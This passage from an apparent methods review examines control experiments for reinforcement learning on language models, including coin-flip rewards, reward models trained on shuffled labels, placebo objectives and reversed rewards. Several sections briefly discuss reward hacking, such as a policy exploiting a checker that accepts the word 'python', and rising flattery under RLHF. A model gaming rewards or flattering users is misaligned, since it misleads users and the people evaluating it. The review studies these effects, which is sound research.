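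This is evidence against the idea that only Qwen2.5-Math responds to random rewards, as are the gains Mao and colleagues got with OLMo-2. QwQ-32B is weaker evidence because Qwen's developers also made it.

The Llama result is weaker evidence against contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that both the base model of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, and past AIME problems are public. The limit on answer length could also have contributed to the gain. Models of this type write long chains of reasoning, and training capped answers at 8,192 tokens. If the test used the same limit, some answers may have been cut off before reaching a result, and training that only shortened them would have raised the score.

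Strength alone doesn't predict which models gain, either. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 36.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct at 36.8%, but coin-flip rewards eventually improved only the Qwen model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* found no comparable gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and takes this as evidence that contamination is not enough to produce one. If the model does improve, it is a counterexample to the importance of strength, and if it doesn't, it is a contaminated model that coin-flip rewards failed to help.

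### A low starting score

The size of the gain also depends on the model's score before training, which a poor prompt can lower. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with scores from official releases and standardized evaluations. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without it.

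Shao and colleagues' tests with other prompts show how much this could matter. The table gives the untrained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and the share of its responses from which the grading program could extract an answer.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A short label, "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
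| Prompt from the Sober Reasoning project | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The coin-flip run ended at 70.8%, only 2 points above the untrained model's score with placeholder text. With the default prompt, the grading program could not read about a fifth of the answers. If those answers counted as wrong, the model got 62.6% of the readable ones right. At that accuracy, making every answer readable would have added 13.2 points without any improvement in mathematics.

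But readability can't be the whole explanation. With the placeholder text, the same calculation gives 81.8% for the readable answers, so the placeholder affected more than their format. Training on coin flips and changing the prompt may both move the model out of the same poor way of answering. Shao and colleagues found that models trained with the default prompt, the short label and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt reached similar accuracies. If this holds for coin flips, the gain from a starting score of 63.2% would be nearer 8 points than 21.

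A low starting score explains why there was room to improve but not why the score rose, so it is compatible with any of the three main explanations. It suggests that the headline figure of 21.4 points partly reflects the choice of prompt, and that experimenters should compare arms under more than one prompt.

### Why the question remains open

*Checking the Checkers* calls the debate unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, their treatment of clipping and their models. Any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. None of the studies varies clipping, problem novelty and the base model together while keeping the prompt and software fixed and running enough repeats to average out chance. An experiment that did this would distinguish between most of the predictions in the first table.

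The review does find agreement that a model's existing tendencies can outweigh the effect expected from the reward's accuracy, and that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful. The second point affects how to use the control. A developer who tested only on MATH-500 might have concluded that correct rewards raised scores just 7.7 points more than random ones. On RandomCalculation, only correct rewards worked.

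No single explanation seems to cover all the results. Clipping is the best-supported cause of the rise in Python use, though most of the support comes from one team. Contamination best explains why the gains mostly disappear on new problems. The successful runs without clipping suggest that a model can also move by chance to a better way of answering, which it then tends to keep.

### Similar gains by different routes

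Whichever explanation is right, rewards assigned by coin flip added 21.4 points, so the content of the real reward was not necessary for a gain of that size with this model, algorithm and test. Shao and colleagues' breakdown of the test problems at step 150 suggests that training on correct answers did not simply work in the same way and add a little more.

They sorted the problems by whether the model used Python before and after training. The table below shows their percentages converted to numbers of problems. The "change" columns show how many more problems in each group the model solved after training than before.

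| Before → after | Coin flips: problems | Coin flips: change | Correct answers: problems | Correct answers: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python → Python | 268 | −9 | 165 | +14 |
| Python → plain language | 57 | +7 | 160 | +32 |
| Plain language → Python | 142 | +64 | 72 | +36 |
| Plain language → plain language | 33 | +16 | 103 | +62 |
| Total | 500 | +78 | 500 | +144 |

When coin flips determined the rewards, 64 of the 78 additional correct answers came from problems where the model switched to Python. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, 36 of the 144 additional correct answers came from such problems. The largest improvement in that run came from problems the model answered in plain language both before and after training.

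By step 150, the share of answers with Python had risen from 65% to 82% under coin-flip rewards and fallen from 65% to 47.4% under correct rewards. A before-and-after comparison of the correct-reward run alone would show a drop of 17.6 points. Comparing the two runs at step 150 shows that the information in the correct rewards lowered Python use by 34.6 points, because without it Python use would have risen by 17 points.

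## Reward models trained on shuffled labels

A coin flip is a natural stand-in for a program that returns 1 or 0, but a cruder one for a reward model, which differs from a coin in ways unrelated to human preferences. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time and usually gives similar texts similar scores. It also starts as a pretrained language model that has already learned many associations. If flattery rises under a reward model but not under coin flips, any of these properties could be the reason.

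A reward model trained on shuffled labels has the same architecture, starting weights, prompts and responses as the real reward model, but lacks the human judgments because developers randomize which response in each pair counts as the preferred one. They then train the policy on its scores. Suppose flattery ends up at 35% with the real reward model, 27% on average with several shuffled ones, and 22% when coin flips set the rewards. The human labels then account for 8 of the 13 points between the real reward model and the coin flips. The other 5 come from using a reward model instead of coin flips, even with shuffled labels.

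### Four procedures called shuffling

Experimenters can randomize the labels before training the reward model, or keep the real reward model and permute its scores while training the policy. Each method has two common variants.

| Procedure | What it destroys | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the winner of each pair with a probability of 50% | All information about which response people preferred | The prompts, the responses and their pairing |
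| Exchange labels between prompts | The link between a label and its pair | How often the first response wins |
| Permute scores among the responses to one prompt | The link between a score and its response | Each prompt's set of scores, including its average and spread |
| Permute scores across prompts | The links between a score and both its response and its prompt | The overall distribution of scores |

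Exchanging labels between prompts can fail without anyone noticing. Many datasets list the preferred response first, so every label is the same and exchanging them changes nothing. A subtler problem arises if the first response always comes from a stronger model. If that model's responses are preferred in 70% of pairs, the exchange preserves that rate, and the reward model can still learn to favor the stronger model's style. Setting each pair's label with a separate coin flip avoids both problems.

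Permuting scores across prompts can make the control noisier than the real run, because reward-model scores may vary more between prompts than between responses to the same prompt. If the standard deviation is 2 between prompts and 0.5 within a prompt, the scores in a permuted group will have a standard deviation of about 2.06, roughly four times that of a real group. GRPO would remove this difference by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but RLOO would make much larger updates.

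During policy training, shuffling scores among responses to the same prompt gives the closest match, as it does when a program assigns the rewards. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) proposes this control for a method that rewards a small model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and adds a small bonus for a certain pattern of uncertainty in the reasoning. The control would shuffle only the bonuses, and only among answers that agree with the majority.

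The reported control used fresh random bonuses rather than shuffled ones, but even this rougher version changed the interpretation of one result. On CriticBench, which tests whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, the untrained model scored 67.8%. Accuracy was 66.8% after training without bonuses and 68.0% after training with either real or random bonuses. Both kinds of bonus therefore mostly prevented a loss, and the content of the real ones made no visible difference.

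In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama chat models to imitate answers that people had written on Reddit and StackExchange, giving more weight to the answers that other people had preferred. These models predicted unseen human answers less well than models trained with equal weights. The team then shuffled the weights among the answers to each question, once per run, and kept them fixed during training. They did ten of these runs for each of four combinations of model and dataset. All 40 runs also predicted human answers less well than training with equal weights, and the drop was at least as large as with real preferences.

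The formula for KL divergence explains why. If a question has $K$ equally common human answers and training gives them weights $q_i$ that add up to 1, the distance from the human distribution to the training target is

$$-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\ln(Kq_i),$$

which is the same in whatever order the weights appear. With two answers weighted 88% and 12%, the distance is 0.43 nats whichever answer gets the larger weight. The uneven weighting was enough to make the models less human-like, and the preferences determined which answers gained. This was weighted imitation, though, and reinforcement learning may behave differently.

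### Flipping only some of the labels

Reward models usually learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the score of response A exceeds that of response B by $\Delta$, people prefer A with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Now flip a random share $e$ of the labels. A counts as the winner if people preferred A and the label stayed the same, or if people preferred B and the label flipped:

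$$P'=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=e+(1-2e)P.$$

If people prefer A to B 80% of the time and a quarter of the labels are flipped, A wins 65% of the comparisons in the training data. The reward gap the model learns between A and B falls from 1.39 to 0.62. The table shows the gap at other flip rates, along with the factor by which an ideal optimizer at $\beta=1$ would multiply the odds of A over B.

| Labels flipped | Gap learned when $P=0.8$ | Factor for the odds of A | Gap learned when $P=0.99$ |
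|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 4.00 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 2.85 | 2.11 |
| 25% | 0.62 | 1.86 | 1.07 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100% | −1.39 | 0.25 | −4.60 |

Flipping labels shrinks strong preferences the most. When 25% of labels are flipped, a reward gap of 1.39 keeps 45% of its size, while a gap of 4.60 keeps only 23%. The preferred response still scores higher at any flip rate below 50%. With unlimited data, best-of-n would therefore pick much the same responses with 40% of labels flipped as with clean labels, and GRPO would undo most of the shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

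With limited data, the flips also make the reward model less accurate. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is flipped, the gap for a weak preference is multiplied by $1-2e$, while the sampling noise stays about the same. Measuring that preference equally well then takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, or 4 times as many when 25% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many at 40%.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on dialogue preferences using direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model ranked two responses correctly 63.3% of the time with clean labels, 62.9% with 20% of labels flipped at random, and 57.0% with 40% flipped at random. When the flips depended on response length, flipping only 10% lowered accuracy to 51.7%, probably because the model can learn errors that follow a pattern but not random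 ones.

A policy's outputs can get worse at lower flip rates than its rankings do. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a judge model compared the outputs of DPO trained on flipped labels with those of DPO trained on clean labels. The flipped-label model's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean equal quality.

### The same formula for faulty checkers

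Programs that check answers make errors too. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If $r^*$ is the reward that a perfect checker would give and $\tilde r$ is the actual reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^++(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

Setting both error rates to $e$ gives the label-flip formula again. *Checking the Checkers* calls the factor in parentheses $J$ and reviews a theory in which the speed of learning is proportional to $J$, so learning stops when $J$ is zero and reverses when $J$ is negative. One of the reviewed studies roughly fits this theory. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct, and it learned nothing at 50%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only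 slower learning.

A reward model averages over the flips in its training data before it scores the policy's responses, whereas a checker with random errors adds new noise to each response. GRPO can't undo that noise and sometimes makes it worse. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. Flipping 25% of the rewards raises the share of rewarded answers to 30% and the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.30 to 0.46. The average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers falls to about a third, from 3.33 to 1.09, even though $J$ is a half.

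### Running a dose series

A single reward model trained on fully shuffled labels produces one arbitrary set of scores, so it has the same weakness as a single fixed random reward. It is better to train reward models with different shares of the labels flipped, such as 0%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 50%, and to use several independent shuffles at 50%. If drift shrinks steadily as more labels are flipped, the pattern is hard to explain by chance. The average drift at 50% estimates how much remains without human preferences. Under GRPO, drift may barely change at low flip rates and then drop sharply.

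To make neighboring doses easier to compare, the experimenter can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each pair and flip the pair if that number is below $e$. Each dose then includes all the flips from lower doses.

A reward model with all its labels reversed is a useful additional control. It exerts about as much pressure as the real one, in the opposite direction. If human preferences cause a trait to rise, the trait should fall under reversed labels. If it rises under both the real and reversed labels, the pressure itself is a more likely cause. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern when they gave more weight to the answers people liked least. Their models became worse at predicting human answers, just as they had with the preferred answers.

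### Why a shuffled reward model is not neutral

With half the labels flipped, a perfect reward model would give every response to a prompt the same score. An actual reward model learns from a finite number of pairs, so it picks up chance patterns in the labels. If the two responses differ in length in 10,000 pairs, the longer one wins 50% of the time on average after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A typical deviation would therefore teach the reward model to score longer responses about 0.02 higher or lower than shorter ones.

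Under a KL penalty with $\beta=1$, a reward gap of 0.02 would change the odds between two responses by only 2%. But GRPO would turn the scores of a two-response group into advantages of 1 and −1 whether they differed by 0.02 or by 1.39. Unlike rewards assigned by coin flip, the reward model's scores would also favor the same length throughout training, so the updates would accumulate.

GRPO magnifies small bonuses for length or format in the same way. Gwak and Ritter show that this happens with their bonuses whenever all the answers in a group agree.

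*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommendation systems, where the reward is the share of people who named an item. An item that one person in 40 named can get the same advantage as one that all 40 named. In one run with such rewards, the KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A version that also controlled for length trained normally. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generators to the same magnification of small reward differences, because their reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores.

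A fixed pattern in the scores can matter far more than random errors. *Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the share of problems solved on the first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A reward model trained on shuffled labels can contain such patterns by accident, and a policy may exploit them.

### Memorized labels

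A large network can also memorize shuffled labels one by one. Interpretability researchers faced this problem earlier with probes, small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activity. A probe might succeed because the model represents parts of speech, or because the probe learned them from its own training labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this by giving each word a random tag and training the same probe to predict the tags. The paper calls the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the language model. Mao and colleagues present training on random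 rewards as a response to the same problem, since random rewards don't reveal the right answers.

Chemists use a similar test called y-scrambling. They shuffle the measured activities among the molecules in a dataset and refit the model that predicts activity from structure. If the scrambled fit is nearly as good, they distrust the original one.

The corresponding test for a shuffled reward model is its accuracy on its own training labels. Accuracy near 50% would mean the model memorized little, while 90% would mean its scores reflect many arbitrary details. In either case, its accuracy on new pairs with random labels should be close to 50%.

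Random labels remove information from a task, but they can also change what the network has to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in Hewitt and Liang's control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is to memorize a word list. Pretrained knowledge may also help with memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.5% accuracy on random tags by prompting a pretrained model, and questions whether such success must come from the probe alone.

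Shuffling labels only among similar cases can help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an internal state from one point in a chain of reasoning will help a model solve a task. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. Shuffling labels among states at the same position preserves the link between position and label, and all 50 main probes still beat this control. Someone who suspects a reward model favors long answers could likewise exchange labels only among pairs with similar differences in length. The reward model could then still learn the preference for length, but little else.

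### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Pretraining influences reward models even when the labels are real. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and lower ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models differed in the same way before reward-model training.

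To rule out differences in training, the team built its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then persisted. More data made the gap smaller, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. With that much data, reward models based on Qwen still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma. Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities.

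These experiments used real preferences, which gradually reduced the gap. Shuffled labels don't push different reward models toward the same values, so inherited leanings could make up a larger part of any remaining score differences. But the direction of these leanings is hard to predict. A reward model usually starts with a new output layer with random weights, so two shuffled reward models with the same base could turn the same associations into opposite preferences.

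Drift caused by such leanings is still reward-induced, but it could easily be mistaken for generator-prior drift if the policy and the reward model share a base model, since both might favor the same things. Adding an arm with a shuffled reward model from a different family would help distinguish the two causes.

Before training any policy, the experimenter can use the covariance law to check whether each shuffled reward model tends to score the base model's responses higher when they show the trait. If ten shuffled reward models give covariances scattered around zero, their average is probably close to neutral. If nine of the ten tend to score flattering responses higher, something other than the human labels is causing it.

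### Published controls of this kind

Few, if any, published RLHF runs seem to have used a reward model trained on fully shuffled preferences. The two DPO studies of flipped labels flipped at most 30% and 40% of them, because they were testing ways to make training robust to bad data. The closest experiments use other kinds of training.

Gwak and Ritter trained Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on pairs of correct answers. In one arm, they picked both the answers and the winner at random. This arm averaged 27.8% accuracy on four mathematics and science tests, compared with 25.9% for the untrained model. Most of this gain may have come from fine-tuning on the answers in the pairs, which they did before DPO in every arm. When they instead chose winners by how confident the model was in its answers, accuracy was only 26.8%. If they had compared this result only with the untrained model, the confidence scores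 would have looked useful.

In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained four models to represent actions as similar when people judged them morally similar. They then measured how often attacks from HarmBench, a safety test, got the models to produce harmful answers. For Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell by 11.45 percentage points after training on the real judgments and by 2.34 points after training on shuffled judgments. For Qwen3-14B, the reductions were 9.15 and 4.36 points.

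The shuffled judgments should not have helped, and the researchers suggest that their choice of checkpoints explains the effect. They had kept the checkpoint from each run whose representations best matched the real human judgments. When they instead tracked Qwen3-8B from the start to the end of training, the shuffled control did not detectably change the attack success rate. Developers of reward models often choose checkpoints similarly, by accuracy on held-out human preferences. For a shuffled reward model, they should either fix the number of updates in advance or choose the checkpoint using held-out labels that are also shuffled.

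## Placebo objectives: real pressure without the suspected ingredient

In a drug trial, a placebo looks like the medicine but lacks its active ingredient. A placebo objective is a reward that a model can learn to earn, so training pushes steadily in one direction, but it lacks the ingredient suspected of causing the drift. Suppose a model becomes more flattering during RLHF, and its developers suspect that the annotators preferred flattering answers. They could train another copy with a reward for correct spelling. If flattery rose just as much in that copy, the annotators' preference would not be needed to explain the rise.

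Coin-flip rewards give a model no target, and a reward model trained on shuffled labels gives it an arbitrary one. With a placebo, the experimenter picks the target, and that choice determines which question the experiment can answer.

| Placebo reward | What the model can still learn | What the reward lacks | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | To write longer answers | Everything else people preferred | Is length enough to produce the drift? |
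| Format alone | To present answers as instructed | Whether the answer is right | Is tidier presentation enough? |
| Wrong answers | To reach a particular answer | Correct targets | Do the targets have to be right? |
| General helpfulness | To be useful in the same conversations | The specific trait | Would any sensible reward on these conversations do? |
| Reversed reward | To do the opposite | The intended direction | Does the model respond to this reward at all? |

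A related control keeps the stream of rewards but breaks its link to the model's answers. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a language model. One copy earned its rewards, and the "yoked" copy received the same rewards whatever it answered. The design comes from animal experiments on learned helplessness. In every pair, the copy that had earned its rewards learned a new task faster afterwards. Copies trained without any reward signal learned about as fast as the yoked ones, so the gap came mostly from a benefit of earning rewards rather than harm from unearned ones.

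Yoked rewards resemble coin flips more than a placebo, because the yoked copy can do nothing to earn more. They improve on coin flips by matching the real rewards in number and timing. But twins start out good at the same questions, so the yoked copy may get more reward on questions it also answers correctly. If the twins sample their answers independently, GRPO removes this link between reward and correctness at the start of training, because it compares each answer only with others to the same question.

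### Rewarding length alone

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that a reward for length alone reproduced much of the measured improvement from RLHF. The result is several years old and may not hold for current reward models, but the design is still useful. However, if the judges who measure the improvement prefer long answers, the placebo's success may reflect that preference as well as what RLHF taught the model.

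An experimenter can build a length-only reward from the reward model under suspicion. For each prompt, fit a straight line that predicts the score $r$ from the length of the response. Call the fitted part $r_{\text{len}}$ and the remainder $r_{\text{rest}}$. For any trait $s$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)=\mathrm{Cov}(s,r_{\text{len}})+\mathrm{Cov}(s,r_{\text{rest}}).$$

Under a strong KL penalty, drift is proportional to these covariances, so the drift from the full reward is the sum of the drifts from its parts. If flattery has a covariance of 0.06 with the full score and 0.04 with the length part, then at $\beta=1$ the full reward should raise flattery by about 6 percentage points and the length part alone by about 4. Under a weaker penalty, the drifts from the parts no longer sum to the drift from the full reward.

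Without a penalty, a reward that rises with length pushes answers towards the maximum the software allows. Scoring responses by how close they come to the average length in the real run avoids this. Multiplying the placebo's scores by 10 to strengthen the pressure works only with some algorithms. It has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10 in the ideal KL-penalized problem, but GRPO's normalization cancels it almost completely when there is no KL penalty.

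### Format, wrong answers and Python

Shao and colleagues tried several placebos on Qwen2.5-Math-7B alongside their coin flips. The format reward was 1 if the response contained a non-empty answer box, which the model's default prompt requests, and 0 otherwise. For the wrong-answer reward, the team labeled each training problem with the model's most common answer and kept only the problems where that label was wrong. A response earned 1 if it matched the label.

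| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 by the end of training | Answers with Python at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points | 47.4% |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 points | 86.0% |
| Format | 13.8 points | 93.2% |

Rewarding wrong answers captured most of the gain from rewarding correct ones. The 5-point difference between the two runs reflects both the labels and the choice of problems, because the wrong-answer run used only problems the model usually failed. A cleaner comparison would add a run with correct labels on those same problems.

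At step 150, halfway through training, the format run was at 71.4%, a gain of 22.0 points. Much of that gain had disappeared by the end, so a shorter experiment would have made format look considerably more important.

Two further rewards targeted habits directly. One rewarded only responses that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of the model's answers contained code, and its accuracy rose at least as much as when the team prompted it to use Python. The other rewarded any response in which no string appeared more than 10 times, and it also improved both Qwen2.5-Math models, the 7B and the 1.5B. Neither reward did much for models from other families, and the one against repetition made some of them worse.

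### How a placebo can carry the ingredient

None of these placebos includes the right answers, but several favor habits that accompany right answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the truth, so matching them requires mostly sound reasoning. A response can't match any label unless the grading program can extract an answer from it, so the wrong-answer reward also rewards correct formatting.

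A single problem shows how this can work. Say that 50% of a model's responses match the wrong label, 10% are correct, 20% give some other wrong answer, and 20% have no readable answer. The reward's covariances with correctness and with readability are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{correct:}\quad &0-0.1\times0.5=-0.05,\\ \text{readable:}\quad &0.5-0.8\times0.5=+0.10.\end{aligned}$$

Training makes the correct answer to this problem less likely and a readable answer more likely. The wrong answer doesn't help on other problems, but the tendency to give readable answers carries over, so test accuracy can rise.

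An inverted reward goes to every response that is not correct. In the example, unreadable responses would receive it too, and its covariance with readability would be −0.02. Wu and colleagues tested both this reward and a reward for wrong labels on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using their newly generated arithmetic problems. They gave partial credit for near misses because exact matches to long decimals were too rare to learn from. Performance collapsed quickly under the inverted reward. Rewarding wrong labels left it near its starting level or raised it slightly and unsteadily, and these small gains faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the model learning the format. Because "rewarding wrong answers" can mean either of these placebos, and their effects differ greatly, a report of such a control should specify which one it used.

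### Checking the covariance before training

The covariance law shows what goes wrong when a placebo $r_{\text{pl}}$ correlates with the trait under the base model. To a first approximation, the difference between the real arm and the placebo arm is

$$T(M,A,r)-T(M,A,r_{\text{pl}})\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)-\mathrm{Cov}(s,r_{\text{pl}})\Big].$$

If flattery has a covariance of 0.10 with the real reward and 0.06 with the placebo, the arms will differ by about 4 points at $\beta=1$. An experimenter who assumed the placebo was neutral would attribute 4 points of drift to the real reward, although replacing that reward with coin flips would have removed 10.

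The check takes no training:

- Sample about 16 responses to each of 500 prompts from the base model.
- Score every response with the placebo, and record whether it has the trait.
- Calculate the covariance within each prompt and average over the prompts.

If the trait and the reward each occur half the time, this sample estimates their covariance to within about 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points of drift at $\beta=1$. If the experiment will use GRPO, which magnifies small differences in reward, the covariance should be computed with the advantages instead of the raw scores.

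Shao and colleagues' figures from before training allow a rough version of the check for the Python reward, with correctness as the trait:

| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −0.016 |
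| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −0.004 |

The covariance is clearly positive only for the two models whose accuracy rose substantially under the Python reward. These figures pool all the problems, so part of each covariance may come from differences between easy and hard ones. Still, calculating them beforehand would have shown that a Python reward was not a neutral placebo for the Math models. Covariance is also symmetric, so for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at $\beta=1$, rewarding Python should raise accuracy by about 7.5 points, and rewarding accuracy should raise Python use by the same amount.

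Researchers may be able to repair a placebo that fails the check by adjusting its scores. For each prompt, they can split the responses into those with the trait and those without it, then subtract each group's average placebo score from the scores in that group. Both groups then average zero, so the placebo's covariance with the trait is zero, but the scores still differ between responses within each group.

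Passing the check doesn't guarantee neutrality. The wrong-answer reward must have a negative covariance with correctness on any training problem where the model sometimes gives the rewarded wrong label and sometimes the right answer, yet it raised test accuracy by 24.1 points. The experimenter should therefore also check traits that could produce the drift indirectly, such as readability and Python use. Covariances also change as the policy changes, so the measurement is worth repeating with samples from a checkpoint partway through training.

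### The same conversations with a different reward

A developer who adds new training data along with a new reward changes two things at once. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI faced this problem in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and trained a model with rewards for showing those traits. The new material made up 5% of the training mixture. On 44 of 53 independent evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness in health care, the model did better than one given the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

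Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations alone were responsible by training another model on the same mixture, but with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the trait reward. They compared both models with the baseline on 10 representative evaluations. After correction for multiple tests, the trait reward produced a significant improvement on 7 evaluations and the helpfulness reward on none.

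This is strong evidence that the conversations alone were not enough to produce the improvement, and that it depended on what the reward favored. A direct test of one reward against the other would strengthen the evidence, since finding one result significant and the other not doesn't establish that the two differ. The error bars also reflect variation among test questions, not among repeated training runs.

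The comparison doesn't show which part of the trait reward mattered. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good response, such as retracting a particular medical claim that the assistant could not verify. If the helpfulness reward applied the same general standard everywhere, the two rewards differed in specificity as well as in the behavior they encouraged. A closer placebo would use equally detailed criteria for something harmless, like clear paragraphing. Helpfulness also isn't neutral here, because the team designed the conversations so that being generally helpful would not be enough, and on some of them a reward for following instructions could favor the behavior that the trait reward discouraged.

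The trait model also refused more often on the alignment evaluations, in 23.9% of cases compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that neither model refused, and the trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. Refusal therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But training influenced which questions were excluded, so the remaining ones may not be representative. A run that rewarded only refusal on the same conversations would test the explanation more directly.

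### Reversing the reward

Reversing a reward's sign preserves its information but reverses the preference. Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) did this in *LocusRL* with a small neural network, not a language model, that learned to play Connect Four. Every run kept the reward for winning or losing. Some runs also scored each move using a set of hand-written rules, and others added the same score with its sign reversed. Each condition had three training seeds with matched starting weights, and each trained network played 60 test games.

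| Seed | Game result only | With move scores | With reversed move scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 wins | 30 wins | 1 win |
| 2 | 27 wins | 27 wins | 1 win |
| 3 | 38 wins | 27 wins | 3 wins |
| Win rate | 57.2% | 46.7% | 2.8% |

The network responded strongly to the move scores, with a gap of 43.9 points between the two versions that used them. But the original version did no better than the runs without scores. It did worse in two seeds, though three seeds are too few to establish that the scores did harm. Without the runs that left the scores out, the gap would have made the scores look extremely valuable. The scores may have been unhelpful because the rules were faulty, since a move could count as a successful block even when the opponent could still win on the next turn.

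Reversing only the sign of the rules' scores also changed how much reward the network received in different situations. Winning the game still earned 1 point, but the rules' extra point for a winning move became a 1-point penalty, so a winning move earned nothing overall. Missing an available win, which the original rules usually penalized by 0.8, now earned 0.8 each time. The network could therefore collect more reward by postponing a win than by taking it. Its training games were longer, with 11.3 recorded moves per game compared with 6.6 under the original scores, and 44% of those moves had a nonzero score, compared with 31%.

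A reversed reward is therefore a good test of whether a model responds to a signal, but measuring the signal's benefit requires a baseline arm without the signal.

### Removing an ingredient or adding it alone

Most of these placebos reward a single ingredient alone. The alternative is to remove the ingredient from the full reward. Shao and colleagues did this with compound rewards that gave credit only when a response met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". In these runs of about 60 steps, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-answer reward improved MATH-500 scores as much as before, but its gains shrank on harder competition problems. Rewarding correct answers still improved the model.

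The compound rewards add a strong preference against Python rather than just removing a preference for it. This complicates the obvious reading that the format reward had worked through Python, while correct answers could improve the model by other means. Suppose that 85% of the model's answers with Python and 68% of its other answers have an answer box, which fits the overall share of readable answers. At $\beta=1$, the format reward would raise Python use from 65% to 67.8%. The compound reward would lower it to 46.1%, whereas a reward that was neutral about Python would leave it at 65%.

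This matters because the model was much weaker without Python. If it had given up Python and its plain-language answers had stayed as accurate as before, its score would have fallen from 49.4% to 28.0%. A format reward that produces no gain under that handicap might still improve the model in other ways. Giving answers with and without Python the same average reward on each problem, as in the repair for a correlated placebo, would remove the preference without banning Python.

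In OLMo2-7B-SFT, the ban had the opposite effect. This model wrote Python in 98.0% of its answers and was less accurate when it did. The format and wrong-answer rewards lowered its score, but with the ban added they raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points. The ban itself probably caused these gains, so the compound run can't be treated as the original reward with something removed. The ban also made rewards scarce at first. If every answer had a 2% chance of avoiding Python, only 28% of groups of 16 would contain at least one response that could earn a reward.

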